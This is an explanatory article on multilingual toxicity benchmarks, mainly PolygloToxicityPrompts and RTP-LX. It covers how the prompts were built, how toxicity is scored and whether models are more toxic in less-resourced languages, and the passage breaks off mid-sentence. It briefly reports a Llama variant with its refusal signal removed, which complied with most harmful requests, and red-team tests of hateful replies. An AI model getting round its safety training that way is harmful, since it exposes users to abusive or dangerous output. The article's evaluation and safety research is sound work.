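# What multilingual toxicity benchmarks show about the limits of safety training in language models

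## What is toxic text generation, and how are language models trained to avoid it?

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, generates toxic text when it produces insulting, hateful, threatening or otherwise abusive language. Researchers mostly use "toxicity" to mean rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Developers train their models to avoid it. They do most of this training and testing in English, although people all over the world use the same models in their own languages.

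Multilingual toxicity benchmarks are sets of test prompts that measure how well safety training prevents toxic output in languages other than English. The main one, *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), collected 425,000 prompts in 17 languages and used a sample of them to test 62 models. What such a test can show depends on where a model's toxic output comes from and which part of the training is meant to prevent it.

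### How a next-token predictor comes to write abuse

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A sampling program picks one, usually at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In pretraining, the first stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in a huge body of human writing. This is the only objective, and it doesn't distinguish toxic text from harmless text. An accurate model therefore gives an insult a high probability in contexts where people on the web tended to write one, and an insult already in the text makes another more likely.

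In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "toxic degeneration" for a model's tendency to produce toxic text when it continues a prompt, even a harmless one. They took 100,000 sentences from a large collection of English web pages, drawing equal numbers from each quarter of the toxicity scale because toxic sentences are fairly rare online. They then cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about twelve tokens on average, as the prompt.

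For that scale they used Perspective API, an automatic classifier from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. The service gives each text a score from 0 to 1; a sample comment in Google's *Get started with Perspective API* scores 0.9. The score is based on the definition of toxicity above, which comes from Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* page. That page also lists narrower scores for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity. The classifier was trained on comments from Wikipedia and news sites. Its developers calibrated it, so Gehman and colleagues read a score as the probability that a text is toxic. A score of 0.9 therefore means that the text is almost certainly toxic, not that it is extremely abusive, and a plain schoolyard insult can score higher than a veiled threat. Most studies count a text as toxic if it scores 0.5 or more. The service handles 18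 languages, including Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Like any classifier, it makes mistakes, and these differ between languages. Jigsaw will switch it off on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

Gehman and colleagues had GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and two settings of a model called CTRL write 25 short continuations of each prompt. When the prompt was toxic, at least one of the 25 continuations had a toxicity score of 0.5 or higher in 82 to 90% of cases, depending on the model. Even when the prompt was harmless, the figure was 44 to 60%, and it was 50% for GPT-3, by far the largest model. Taking the worst of 25 attempts is a severe test, and a user who asks once will see abuse much less often, but a service that answers millions of people makes many attempts. Among the harmless prompts that led every model to produce toxic text, many had an opening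 quotation mark or broke off in the middle of a stock phrase, after words like "full of".

The researchers then looked for the source of the toxicity in the training text. They estimated that 4.3% of the roughly eight million web documents GPT-2 learned from were toxic, or about 340,000, even though OpenAI had used a blocklist to keep out offensive forums and words. An openly available imitation of the same collection had a rate of 2.1%. At least 63,000 of GPT-2's documents had also been shared on forums that Reddit has since banned or put behind a warning. The models therefore had many toxic examples to imitate, but bad sources cannot be the whole explanation. When the researchers set CTRL to write in the style of Wikipedia, it was much less toxic than the other models when given no prompt, but nearly as toxic when given one.

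### What each stage of training changes

**Pretraining on filtered text.** Developers can first remove the most toxic text from the pretraining data. The simplest way is to filter it with a list of bad words. mC4, a web collection in 107 languages, excludes every page that contained a word on such a list. When Jain and colleagues sampled five million mC4 documents in search of toxic prompts, they found toxicity rates below 0.01% for nine of the languages they studied, including Arabic, Czech, French and Korean. The rates were higher for the other languages, so the same filtering method had cleaned some languages better than others.

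Word lists miss abuse that uses ordinary words. In a small experiment, Gehman and colleagues barred GPT-2 from producing any word on a list of slurs and profanities, but the share of harmless prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell only from 48% to 43%. Some further pretraining on non-toxic documents brought it down to 23%.

Newer pipelines add toxicity classifiers to the word lists. Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026) point out in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* that such classifiers can mistake local idioms, dialect words and reclaimed slurs for abuse. Filters that rely on these classifiers then remove writing by the people they are meant to protect, especially in languages the classifiers handle poorly.

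Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question about a noisy neighbour, it may answer, add more questions, or write the kind of hostile reply the question might get on an internet forum.

In the next stage, instruction tuning, developers train the base model further on examples of instructions with good answers. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but the text now consists of helpful replies, nearly all of them civil, and the model learns to answer its input rather than continue it. Some developers have done this in many languages at once. The models that Jain and colleagues tested include Aya101 and the Bloomz series, which were both trained this way.

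Preference tuning shows a model worse answers alongside better ones, which training on good examples alone does not do. The data are usually pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better, and training makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. In PPO, the older method, developers first train a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its ratings as a reward. DPO skips the separate model and trains on the pairs directly. KTO and IPO are later variants.

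For example, *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) introduces a safety dataset with over 4,000 entries in each of 12 European languages. Each entry has a harmful question, a "chosen" answer, which is always a refusal, and a "rejected" answer that does what the question asks.

Safety training doesn't delete what the model learned in pretraining. Krasnodębska and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 3.1 70B from which another developer had removed the internal signal associated with refusing. The normal model answered about 3% of their harmful questions in English, while the altered one answered 81%. Safety training seems to give the model a habit of refusing rather than remove its ability to answer, which raises the question of whether a model that learned to refuse in English will also refuse in Czech or Hindi.

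### Why the safety data are mostly English

Pretraining text covers far more languages than the data used in later training stages. The largest web collection inventoried in *ABAQUS* (Massoud and Ahmadi, 2026) spans 1,871 languages. By contrast, Krasnodębska and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Röttger and colleagues in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were in English only. Dan and colleagues describe preference data as concentrated in a few well-resourced languages. Researchers who want to work in other languages often have to translate existing data. *MPO* (2025), a study of safety tuning across languages, started with English preference pairs and translated them with Google Translate.

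Safety data is scarce in languages other than English partly because native speakers who are willing to write and judge abusive text are hard to recruit. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) adds that well-trained language models tend to refuse when asked to write or translate harmful prompts, so safety training in English makes it harder to produce safety data in other languages. Machine translation avoids the refusals but doesn't supply local content. For example, an English prompt about an English-speaking extremist group is still about that group when translated into Swahili.

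Claims of wide language coverage may also be misleading. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, checked 20 datasets separately for Hausa, Swahili and French. They found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili. They warn that a dataset advertised as having 14 languages and 20,000 examples may contain, for one small language, only a few hundred machine-translated prompts that a single person checked.

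### What "low-resource" means

Studies of multilingual models sort languages by resource level, meaning how much text and how many tools exist for each. The usual reference is *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which divides languages into six classes. It measures unlabelled text by the number of Wikipedia pages in a language, and labelled data, such as sentences with marked grammar or sentiment, by the number of datasets in two large catalogues. The last column shows what Jain and colleagues call each class.

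| Class | What exists | Languages | Speakers | Examples | Label in Jain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost nothing | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri | not tested |
| 1 | Some unlabelled text | 222 | 1.0 billion | Bhojpuri, Navajo | not tested |
| 2 | A few labelled datasets | 19 | 0.3 billion | Zulu, Irish | not tested |
| 3 | Much web text, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Hebrew | low |
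| 4 | Very much text, fewer labelled data than class 5 | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean | medium |
| 5 | Plenty of both | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Japanese | high |

The benchmark includes no languages from the bottom three classes, which hold about 98% of the languages and 2.3 billion speakers. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they could only use languages that Perspective API can score, all of which belong to class 3 or higher, so they renamed the top three classes low, medium and high. Indonesian is "low-resource" on their scale, although Massoud and Ahmadi rank it eleventh among the 8,168 languages they scored on available data, models, tests and reference works.

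Other studies classify languages by resource level differently. Jain and colleagues class Italian and Portuguese as medium-resource, while Krasnodębska and colleagues class them as high-resource. Onuoha and colleagues place Swahili in the middle in their audit, but note that other researchers class it as low-resource because it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Joshi and colleagues put Swahili in class 2, below every language in PolygloToxicityPrompts.

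No agreed definition of "low-resource" settles such cases. In *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, Nigatu and colleagues (2024) read 150 papers on "low-resource" languages and found that some defined the term by the amount of data, and others by the number of speakers or experts, missing software, or a language's political standing. Massoud and Ahmadi counted 1,073 languages that researchers had described as low-resource, some with a few hundred speakers and some with over a billion. The six classes still give a rough order. When Massoud and Ahmadi compared languages from two different classes, the one in the higher class had the higher score 96% of the time. But the classes account for only 61% of the variation in the scores, so two languages in the same class can have very different scores. A finding that models do worse in "low-resource languages" therefore means little unless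 one knows which languages the researchers tested.

### Toxic text, harmful answers and outside filters

"Safety" covers several kinds of behaviour, and a model can be good at one and bad at another. For example, a model might avoid rude language but still write a clear guide to laundering money. Jain and colleagues found examples of this difference when they scored English continuations with both Perspective API and Llama Guard, a separate model that flags unsafe content. The two scores had a correlation of 0.78 across the whole set, but some continuations scored very high on one and very low on the other. When a model continued a furious diary entry about a bad day at school in the same style, Perspective API scored the result 0.93 and Llama Guard scored it below 0.01. A continuation of an advertisement for marijuana strains scored 0.08 on Perspective API and 0.93 on Llama Guard.

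Toxicity benchmarks mostly give a model the beginning of a text and score how abusive its continuation is. Often the prompt contains nothing to refuse, and the model fails by picking up an abusive tone or drifting into one. Refusal tests, like those of Krasnodębska and colleagues and Neuwinger and colleagues, ask for something harmful and measure how often the model complies. This is the unsafe-response rate, which some papers call the attack success rate. A low score on one kind of test is at best indirect evidence of how a model would do on the other.

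Many companies also run filters outside the model, on what users type and on what the model returns, so a model may write something vile that no user sees. The benchmarks leave these filters out on purpose. The Allen Institute for AI, which helped to build RealToxicityPrompts, notes that the team analysed GPT-3's output without OpenAI's content filter, and Jain and colleagues switched off the safety settings when they tested GPT-3.5. The scores therefore describe the models and not the products, whose users may well have seen less toxic text. When anyone can download a model, as with Llama 2, whoever runs it decides whether to use a filter.

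## How is toxicity tested in many languages?

Researchers need thousands of Polish prompts to test how a model continues text in Polish. They can collect text that Polish speakers wrote, machine-translate English prompts, or pay native speakers to adapt English prompts to their own culture, a practice known as transcreation. PolygloToxicityPrompts consists mostly of collected text, with some machine translation. RTP-LX, another multilingual set, consists mostly of transcreated prompts. The choice matters because a model's toxicity score depends heavily on the prompts.

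### Building PolygloToxicityPrompts

Jain and colleagues took more than 100 million documents from two large public text collections, mC4 and The Pile. For English, they also used a part of The Pile that another researcher had searched with a list of bad words, which made toxic text easier to find.

They scored all of these documents with Perspective API and sorted those in each language into four bands: below 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75, and 0.75 or more. They then drew 6,250 documents per band in each of the 17 languages, or 25,000 per language. Toxic text is rare, so they took equal samples from each band, as in RealToxicityPrompts, to ensure that half of the documents in every language score 0.5 or more. But this makes the prompts far more toxic than the web as a whole, so the results can't show how often a model produces toxic text in ordinary use.

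Finally, they cut each document in half and used the first half as the prompt. They found the midpoint by counting characters, because some languages, such as Japanese, don't put spaces between words. As a result, a prompt may end in the middle of a word. The prompts average about 400 tokens, or roughly 300 words of English, compared with about twelve tokens in RealToxicityPrompts, so a model has much more text to imitate.

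A large share of the toxic material is pornographic. When Jain and colleagues ran Llama Guard on the roughly 25,000 English prompts, it flagged 8,279 as unsafe, 7,823 of them for sexual content and only 351 for violence and hate. Llama Guard often misses plain rudeness, so these counts probably understate how many prompts are insulting. Still, a model can get a high toxicity score on many of the prompts just by continuing a porn site's advertisement in the same style, which is a different failure from abusing a user.

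The scores that determined the bands may also cover less text than the researchers intended. The researchers shortened only texts over 20 kilobytes, the service's official limit. But *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Talas and Hutchings that the classifier reads only the first 501 characters, a limit that its documentation doesn't mention. An average English prompt is about three times as long. If the 501-character limit applied here, a long page's band depended only on its opening lines, and a model's continuation that turned abusive only after two polite paragraphs would get a low score.

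### Too little toxic text

The sampling plan failed in nine languages where mC4's word filter had reduced the toxicity rate to below 0.01%: Arabic, Czech, Dutch, French, Indonesian, Italian, Korean, Polish and Swedish. At that rate, five million documents contain fewer than 500 toxic ones, but the plan required 12,500 per language for the two upper bands.

To fill the gap, Jain and colleagues used NLLB-3.3B, an openly available translation model, to translate toxic documents from mC4 and The Pile into the nine languages. This produced about 70,000 prompts, or 16.8% of the dataset.

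That percentage understates the importance of the translated prompts. They are all in the nine languages, where they make up nearly a third of the prompts on average. They also come from toxic originals, so if most of them stayed toxic in translation, they account for about 60% of the toxic prompts in these languages. Dan and colleagues list the source of PolygloToxicityPrompts as "natural" in their catalogue of datasets, which is accurate for English or Russian but much less so for the toxic prompts in Czech or Korean.

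Jain and colleagues checked the translations by comparing the toxicity scores of the original and translated texts. The correlation was 0.725, where 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they have no linear relationship. They concluded that a small amount of translated data isn't necessarily a problem, although earlier studies had found that translation programs can add or drop insults.

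The correlation is fairly high, but squaring it gives 0.53, so the original scores account for only about half of the variation in the translated ones. A correlation also doesn't reflect uniform shifts in level. It would still be 1 if every translation scored exactly 0.2 lower than its original. Because Perspective API produced both sets of scores, the comparison can't show whether a Korean reader would find the translation as offensive as an English reader finds the original.

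The collected prompts also depend on the classifier, since it determined which documents counted as toxic. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the classifier's labelled training data as 38 million records, based on comments that users of the service had submitted and Jigsaw had translated into multiple languages. The data are heavily skewed towards English. If the classifier doesn't detect a local insult, a page full of such insults may end up in the lowest band as harmless. The upper bands will then over-represent the kinds of abuse that the classifier detects.

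### Running the test

Testing dozens of models on 425,000 prompts would have taken too much computing power, so Jain and colleagues used a sample of 5,000 prompts per language, spread over the same four bands. Each model wrote ten continuations of up to 512 tokens for every prompt in the sample, so a model tested in all 17 languages produced 850,000 continuations.

Jain and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, to 0.7. Values below 1 favour the most likely tokens and make the continuations more alike. They tried only this setting and note that others might give different toxicity levels.

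The prompts also had no instruction such as "continue this text", only the formatting that a model's documentation required, and the tests used no outside filters. A chat model therefore received half a web page as if a user had typed it. It might continue the page, comment on it or ask what the user wanted, and Perspective API scored the response in each case.

In the detailed results, only seven models have scores for all 17 languages: GPT-3.5 Turbo, Aya101 and five sizes of Bloomz. Most of the others were tested only in languages they were built for or had seen a lot of in training, such as English for the Pythia models, Dutch for GEITje, and English, French, German, Spanish and Italian for Llama 2. The benchmark's findings about differences between languages therefore rest mainly on a few models, while its findings about model size and tuning come largely from English and other European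 languages.

### Three ways to summarise the scores

Suppose that a model writes K continuations for each of N prompts, and let s(p, i) be the toxicity score of continuation i of prompt p. Jain and colleagues compute three figures from these scores:

- **Average toxicity** is the mean of all the scores: (1/N) Σₚ (1/K) Σᵢ s(p, i).
- **Expected maximum toxicity** takes the highest score for each prompt and averages these over the prompts: (1/N) Σₚ maxᵢ s(p, i).
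- **Toxicity probability** is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more: (1/N) × the number of prompts for which maxᵢ s(p, i) ≥ 0.5. Jain and colleagues call it "empirical probability".

Here is a small example with two prompts and three continuations of each:

| | Scores | Mean | Highest | Any score of 0.5 or more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.6 | yes |
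| Prompt B | 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.3 | no |
| Result for the model | | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

The average toxicity is 0.23 and the expected maximum toxicity is 0.45. Only one of the six continuations counts as toxic, but it is enough to bring the toxicity probability to 0.5.

Harmless text usually scores a little above zero, so even a model that rarely produces toxic text has a positive average toxicity. An average of 0.23 doesn't mean that 23% of the continuations are toxic. The smallest Llama 2 chat model, for instance, averaged 0.093 in English, French, German and Spanish but produced a toxic continuation for only 0.7% of the prompts. Small differences between low averages may therefore reflect differences in how the classifier scores harmless text.

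Expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability rise with the number of continuations the model writes, because each one is another chance of a high score. If each continuation had an independent 5% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation would be 40% with ten continuations and 72% with 25. PolygloToxicityPrompts uses ten and RealToxicityPrompts uses 25, so their figures on these two metrics are not directly comparable. Average toxicity doesn't have this problem, since more continuations only make it more precise.

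Models can also rank differently on the three figures. In the high-resource languages, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a higher average toxicity than Aya101 (0.197 against 0.179), but it produced at least one toxic continuation for fewer prompts (26% against 34%). This is likely because GPT-3.5's ten continuations of a prompt resembled one another, so its toxic text was concentrated on fewer prompts. Which model is safer depends on whether the typical continuation or the worst of ten matters more. Jain and colleagues found similar trends with all three figures and mostly report average toxicity.

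All three figures depend on a toxicity classifier, Perspective API, which Jigsaw is about to close. Jain and colleagues advised readers to rescore old results instead of copying them, because Jigsaw keeps retraining the underlying model, but rescoring with it will soon be impossible. Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues rescored 847,420 texts from PolygloToxicityPrompts and archived the scores with the date of each query. The archive covers only the benchmark's own texts, so researchers who test a new model in 2027 will have to score its continuations with another classifier, and their figures won't be comparable with the published ones.

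### RTP-LX and the case for human adaptation

de Wynter, Watts and colleagues (2024), in *RTP-LX*, started from 1,000 English prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. Half of these were openly toxic, and the other half looked harmless but had led to a toxic second half in the original text. For each language, one professional translator adapted the prompts. The translators saw how each original sentence ended, so that they could preserve its intent, and the researchers encouraged them to replace American references with local ones. In Haitian French, for example, George Washington could become Toussaint Louverture. Many references stayed as they were, because the translators felt that a name like Donald Trump needed no replacement. The researchers don't know how many prompts the translators really adapted and how many they only translated.

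The team also collected 50 to 100 new prompts for nearly every language other than English, partly from existing datasets in Hebrew, Danish, Korean and Brazilian Portuguese. These prompts had to be free of profanity, hard to translate into English, and able to elicit an answer that would offend a native speaker. One example is a question about the role of a monarch in a country. It sounds like an ordinary school question in English, but in Thailand criticizing the royal family can have legal consequences.

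Three trained native speakers per language, none of them the translator, then labelled the texts. They rated overall toxicity from 1 to 5 and seven narrower harms, including insults, bias and microaggressions, from 1 to 3. Their agreement averaged 0.62, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is substantial, but they still often disagreed about how toxic a text was.

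To see how much of the toxicity was obvious, de Wynter and colleagues searched the toxic prompts for words on a multilingual list of toxic terms. On average, 24% of the prompts contained a listed word, ranging from 10% in Japanese to 46% in Thai. The rate was about eight percentage points lower for the culture-specific prompts than for the adapted ones. Much of this material would be easy to miss without human labels. The researchers built the set mainly to test whether language models can recognise toxic text, and found that the models did so less reliably than people. Others have used the prompts to test what models write.

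| | RealToxicityPrompts | PolygloToxicityPrompts | RTP-LX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | 1 | 17 | 28 |
| Prompts per language | 100,000 | 25,000 | about 1,100 |
| Source | English web sentences | Web documents, 16.8% machine-translated | Adapted English prompts and local additions |
| Toxicity ratings | Perspective API | Perspective API | Three people per language |

### What each source captures and misses

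Text collected from the web contains the slang a language's speakers use, the targets they attack and the arguments they have, and researchers can gather it in huge quantities. Its content depends on what is online and what earlier filters did not remove. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that web pages may differ from what people type into a chatbot, and that their collection doesn't cover much of the back-and-forth abuse found on social media.

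The prompts also differ from one language to the next. The Russian and Hindi prompts in PolygloToxicityPrompts are unrelated texts with similar toxicity scores. If the toxic Hindi pages were mostly pornography and the Russian ones mostly political rants, a model could score differently in the two languages even if its safety training worked equally well in both. Adding more prompts of the same kind wouldn't remove this difference.

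Machine translation is cheap and, at least in principle, gives every language the same content. The Aya101 team used it to turn RealToxicityPrompts into a multilingual test. But a translation error can make a prompt milder, harsher or meaningless, and a Polish user is unlikely to write a literal translation of an American insult. A model's calm response to such a prompt may be weak evidence of how it would respond to real Polish abuse.

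Transcreation keeps most of the shared content and produces more natural prompts. It can also cover languages that Perspective API can't score, such as Turkish and Finnish, because people do the labelling. The main obstacle is cost. De Wynter and colleagues paid translators between $19 and $54 an hour and produced about a twentieth as many prompts per language as PolygloToxicityPrompts. The prompts in each language also depend on one translator's judgement, and most of the topics still come from American websites. The more freely a translator adapts a prompt, the less comparable it is with the versions in other languages.

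The two teams disagree about which compromise is better. Jain and colleagues argue that human translation is expensive, hard to scale up and open to the translators' cultural biases. De Wynter and colleagues reply that scraping, machine translation and automatic scoring are cheap but miss local expressions and subtler harms. Both criticisms are right, and the methods suit different purposes. A large collection of web text is better for finding out how easily a model produces common kinds of abuse. A question like the one about the Thai monarchy requires someone who knows why it is sensitive.

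### Which prompts draw out the most toxicity?

Jain and colleagues compared the sources directly by giving multilingual models prompts from PolygloToxicityPrompts, RTP-LX and WildChat, a collection of one million real conversations with ChatGPT. WildChat is mostly in English, so they machine-translated user messages to make a set of 1,000 prompts, again spread over the four toxicity bands. They used whole messages instead of cutting them in half. PolygloToxicityPrompts consistently led to the highest average toxicity in the models' responses.

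They suggest that RTP-LX drew out less toxicity because its prompts are shorter. A long toxic passage gives a model more to imitate, and other researchers have found that very long prompts can weaken safety training. For WildChat, they suggest that preference tuning prepares models better for the kinds of messages users send than for raw web text.

Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison can't confirm them. The three sets also differ in topic, in how much of the text is translated and in whether the prompt breaks off in the middle. A model tends to reply to a complete message but to continue an unfinished web page in the same vein. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to cut the same prompts to different lengths and compare the results.

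Other researchers have still chosen the benchmark for its long prompts. For example, *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026), a study of how to make models less toxic, used about 1,500 of them, all in English.

Newer results only partly support the ranking. Krasnodębska and colleagues gave prompts from both datasets to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama and measured how often it responded harmfully, instead of averaging toxicity scores. The normal instruction-tuned model responded harmfully more often to PolygloToxicityPrompts than to RTP-LX in English (4.8% against 2.3%), German (5.8% against 3.9%) and Italian (8.4% against 3.5%). But a version without the internal refusal signal showed this pattern only in English (20% against 8%). In German the two rates were nearly equal, and in Italian RTP-LX drew more harmful responses (22% against 18%). Which prompts are harder therefore depends on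 the language and on how the model was trained.

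## Do models write more toxic text in languages with less training data?

In PolygloToxicityPrompts, models wrote slightly more toxic text in languages with less training data. Jain and colleagues wrote in June 2024 that toxicity rises as good language data become scarcer, and Dan and colleagues repeated this in their 2026 survey. The results are weaker than that suggests, because the difference doesn't grow steadily from one resource level to the next, and the lowest level seems to consist of a single language, Indonesian. Tests from 2025 and 2026 have found larger gaps, but these don't follow resource levels closely either.

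### Results by language and resource level

The comparison between languages uses GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023 version), Aya101, and the Bloomz series, which ranges from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). These models are now several generations old, so their scores are not a guide to current products.

The models had their lowest average toxicity in Russian and Dutch, while all of them wrote highly toxic continuations in Hindi and Czech. Aya101's developers had also found low toxicity in Russian and Dutch using machine-translated prompts, so the low scores in those languages are probably not due to the particular web pages in PolygloToxicityPrompts. English scores were also high, which Jain and colleagues attribute to the benchmark's long prompts.

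They then grouped the languages into three resource levels. The table gives each model's average toxicity and its toxicity probability, which is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. The last column gives the size of the difference between the low and high resource levels, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

| Model | Average, high | Average, medium | Average, low | Probability, high | Probability, medium | Probability, low | Cohen's d, low vs high |
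|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomz-560m | 0.142 | 0.157 | 0.163 | 27.2% | 23.9% | 31.1% | 0.13 |
| Bloomz-1b1 | 0.176 | 0.168 | 0.198 | 34.5% | 28.5% | 37.7% | 0.12 |
| Bloomz-1b7 | 0.179 | 0.169 | 0.230 | 34.9% | 27.9% | 43.3% | 0.25 |
| Bloomz-3b | 0.173 | 0.164 | 0.219 | 33.1% | 26.8% | 41.6% | 0.22 |
| Bloomz-7b1 | 0.182 | 0.169 | 0.222 | 34.2% | 28.9% | 41.6% | 0.19 |
| Aya101 | 0.179 | 0.203 | 0.212 | 34.0% | 35.0% | 39.4% | 0.17 |
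| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.197 | 0.207 | 0.216 | 26.4% | 28.7% | 27.1% | 0.09 |

All seven models had higher average toxicity in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, but only GPT-3.5 Turbo, Aya101 and the smallest Bloomz model became more toxic at each step from high to medium to low. The other four Bloomz models were least toxic in medium-resource languages, which doesn't fit a steady rise in toxicity as resources fall.

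Toxicity probability fits the claim even less well. In every Bloomz model, it fell from high-resource to medium-resource languages. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose from high-resource to medium-resource languages, then fell in low-resource ones. Aya101 is the only model in which both measures rose at both steps.

### How large is the difference?

Whether a difference of 0.02 or 0.04 is large depends on how much the scores vary anyway. Cohen's d expresses a difference between two averages in units of that variation:

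d = (average at low level − average at high level) / √((SD_low² + SD_high²) / 2)

The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores are spread around their average, and Jain and colleagues report it beside each average. Dividing the difference between two averages by their combined SD gives the effect size, d. For Bloomz-7b1, the averages differ by 0.040 and the SDs are 0.23 and 0.20, so d is 0.040 / 0.216, or about 0.19. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, d is 0.019 / 0.215, or about 0.09. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Five of the seven models have a d below 0.2, and the largest value is 0.25.

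If toxicity scores followed a bell curve, a random GPT-3.5 score from the low-resource languages would be higher than a random one from the high-resource languages about 52.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. For Bloomz-7b1, the figure would be about 55%. Toxicity scores don't really follow a bell curve, so these percentages show only roughly how much the two groups overlap.

When GPT-3.5 generated ten continuations for each of 1,000 prompts, 271 prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in low-resource languages and 264 in high-resource languages, a difference a user could hardly have noticed. With Bloomz-7b1, the numbers were 416 and 342, a difference someone running a service might notice. The benchmark's prompts are unusually toxic, so ordinary use would produce far fewer cases.

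The choice of model mattered much more than the resource level of the language. Llama 2 13B Chat averaged 0.076 in English, French, German and Spanish, while GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 0.197 across all the high-resource languages. That difference is more than six times the difference between GPT-3.5's results in low-resource and high-resource languages.

With 5,000 prompts per language, the random choice of prompts would shift an average by only about 0.006 in either direction, so it is unlikely to explain even the small effect of 0.019 for GPT-3.5. The choice of languages is a bigger worry, because more prompts can't make up for testing too few languages.

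### The low level is probably just Indonesian

Indonesian is in class 3 of Joshi and colleagues' scheme, which is the benchmark's low level. Jain and colleagues label Hindi, Russian, Dutch, Italian and Portuguese as medium. *Multilingual Machine Translation with Open Large Language Models at Practical Scale* (2025) sorts 28 languages by the same classes and places Indonesian a level below Arabic, Czech, Hindi, Italian, Korean and Polish. Hardly any other language in the benchmark could therefore belong to the low level.

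*SIB-200* (2023), a topic-classification test in over 200 languages, calls class 3 languages "mid-resource" and only classes 0 to 2 "low-resource". By these definitions, PolygloToxicityPrompts compares one mid-resource language with sixteen high-resource ones.

Indonesian is the only language at the low-resource level, so anything peculiar to its prompts looks like an effect of scarce training data. Some of the toxic Indonesian prompts are machine translations, and both Indonesian samples printed in the paper describe pornographic videos. If such material is more common in the Indonesian prompts than in those for other languages, that alone could raise the scores.

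The results for individual languages don't fit the resource explanation well either. Hindi and Czech, where the models were highly toxic, are medium-resource languages, but so are Russian and Dutch, where the models were least toxic. Jain and colleagues suggest that models do badly in Hindi because most training collections contain little of it, and they cite the averages by resource level as support. But since Hindi is a medium-resource language, it can't account for the higher average among low-resource languages.

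A finer measure of training data might support part of the explanation. The classes don't measure how much text went into any particular model, so Hindi could be in class 4 and still be scarce in training collections. This works less well for Czech and Dutch, which are at opposite ends of the results. Both are well-documented European languages in class 4, and the researchers machine-translated toxic documents for both.

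Part of the pattern may also come from the prompts, or from a classifier that is stricter in some languages than in others. Scores still differed by language among models built specifically for Hindi, Russian or Dutch. OpenHathi, a base model for Hindi, averaged 0.328 in Hindi, among the highest scores of all 62 models. The Russian model ruGPT-3.5 averaged 0.249 in Russian, and the Dutch model GEITje averaged 0.132 in Dutch. This comparison is loose because the models differ in many ways.

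The models also copied the tone of the prompt more closely in some languages than in others. The correlation between the toxicity of a prompt and that of its continuation was about 0.60 in English, Czech and Hindi but only 0.36 in Russian and Chinese. Jain and colleagues suggest that models match the prompt's tone in English because they follow English well, and in Czech and Hindi because they follow these languages badly and behave like base models. This explanation is hard to test because it predicts the same result from strong and weak language skills. The English figure may also be high because the team tested many base models only in English.

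### Larger gaps in newer tests

Krasnodębska and colleagues found larger gaps with a newer model, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. They used two guard models to label each response as safe or harmful, and GPT-4o mini to settle disagreements. On prompts from PolygloToxicityPrompts, between 4.8% and 5.5% of responses were labeled harmful in English, French and Spanish, compared with 11.5% in both Polish and Czech.

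The gap was wider on RTP-LX. The share of harmful responses ranged from 1.7% to 3.9% across English and five other western European languages. It was 6.2% in Czech, 7.7% in Polish, 8.8% in Slovak, 9.0% in Lithuanian, 10.0% in Latvian and 11.0% in Slovenian.

This is better evidence than the 2024 averages. Translators adapted most of the RTP-LX prompts from the same English originals, so a difference in topics can't explain much of the gap. The higher rates also appeared in all six less-resourced languages. But the guard models may make more mistakes in Latvian than in English, and even in Slovenian, 89% of the responses were harmless.

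*Toxicity Red-Teaming* (Hu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) tested six models in the languages of Singapore. Its benchmark, SGToxicGuard, covers English, Chinese, Malay, Tamil and Singlish, a creole-like local variety of English. It has between 1,581 and 2,563 hateful statements per language, some with local slurs. The models were Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o mini, and two tuned for Southeast Asian languages, SeaLLM and SEA-LION.

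In one task, a model had to reply to a hateful statement in conversation. Most models rarely gave a hateful reply. In English, the rate was below 0.4% for five models and 2.9% for SeaLLM. Some rates were much higher in other languages. Mistral gave hateful replies to 9.7% of the statements in Malay and 7.9% in Tamil, and SeaLLM to 14.6% in Tamil. The rate was higher in the other language in 17 of the 24 comparisons with English, no different in four and lower in three.

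In another task, the researchers asked for a social media post that conveyed the same message as the hateful statement. This is closer to a test of whether a model refuses a harmful request. The share of hateful posts was far higher:

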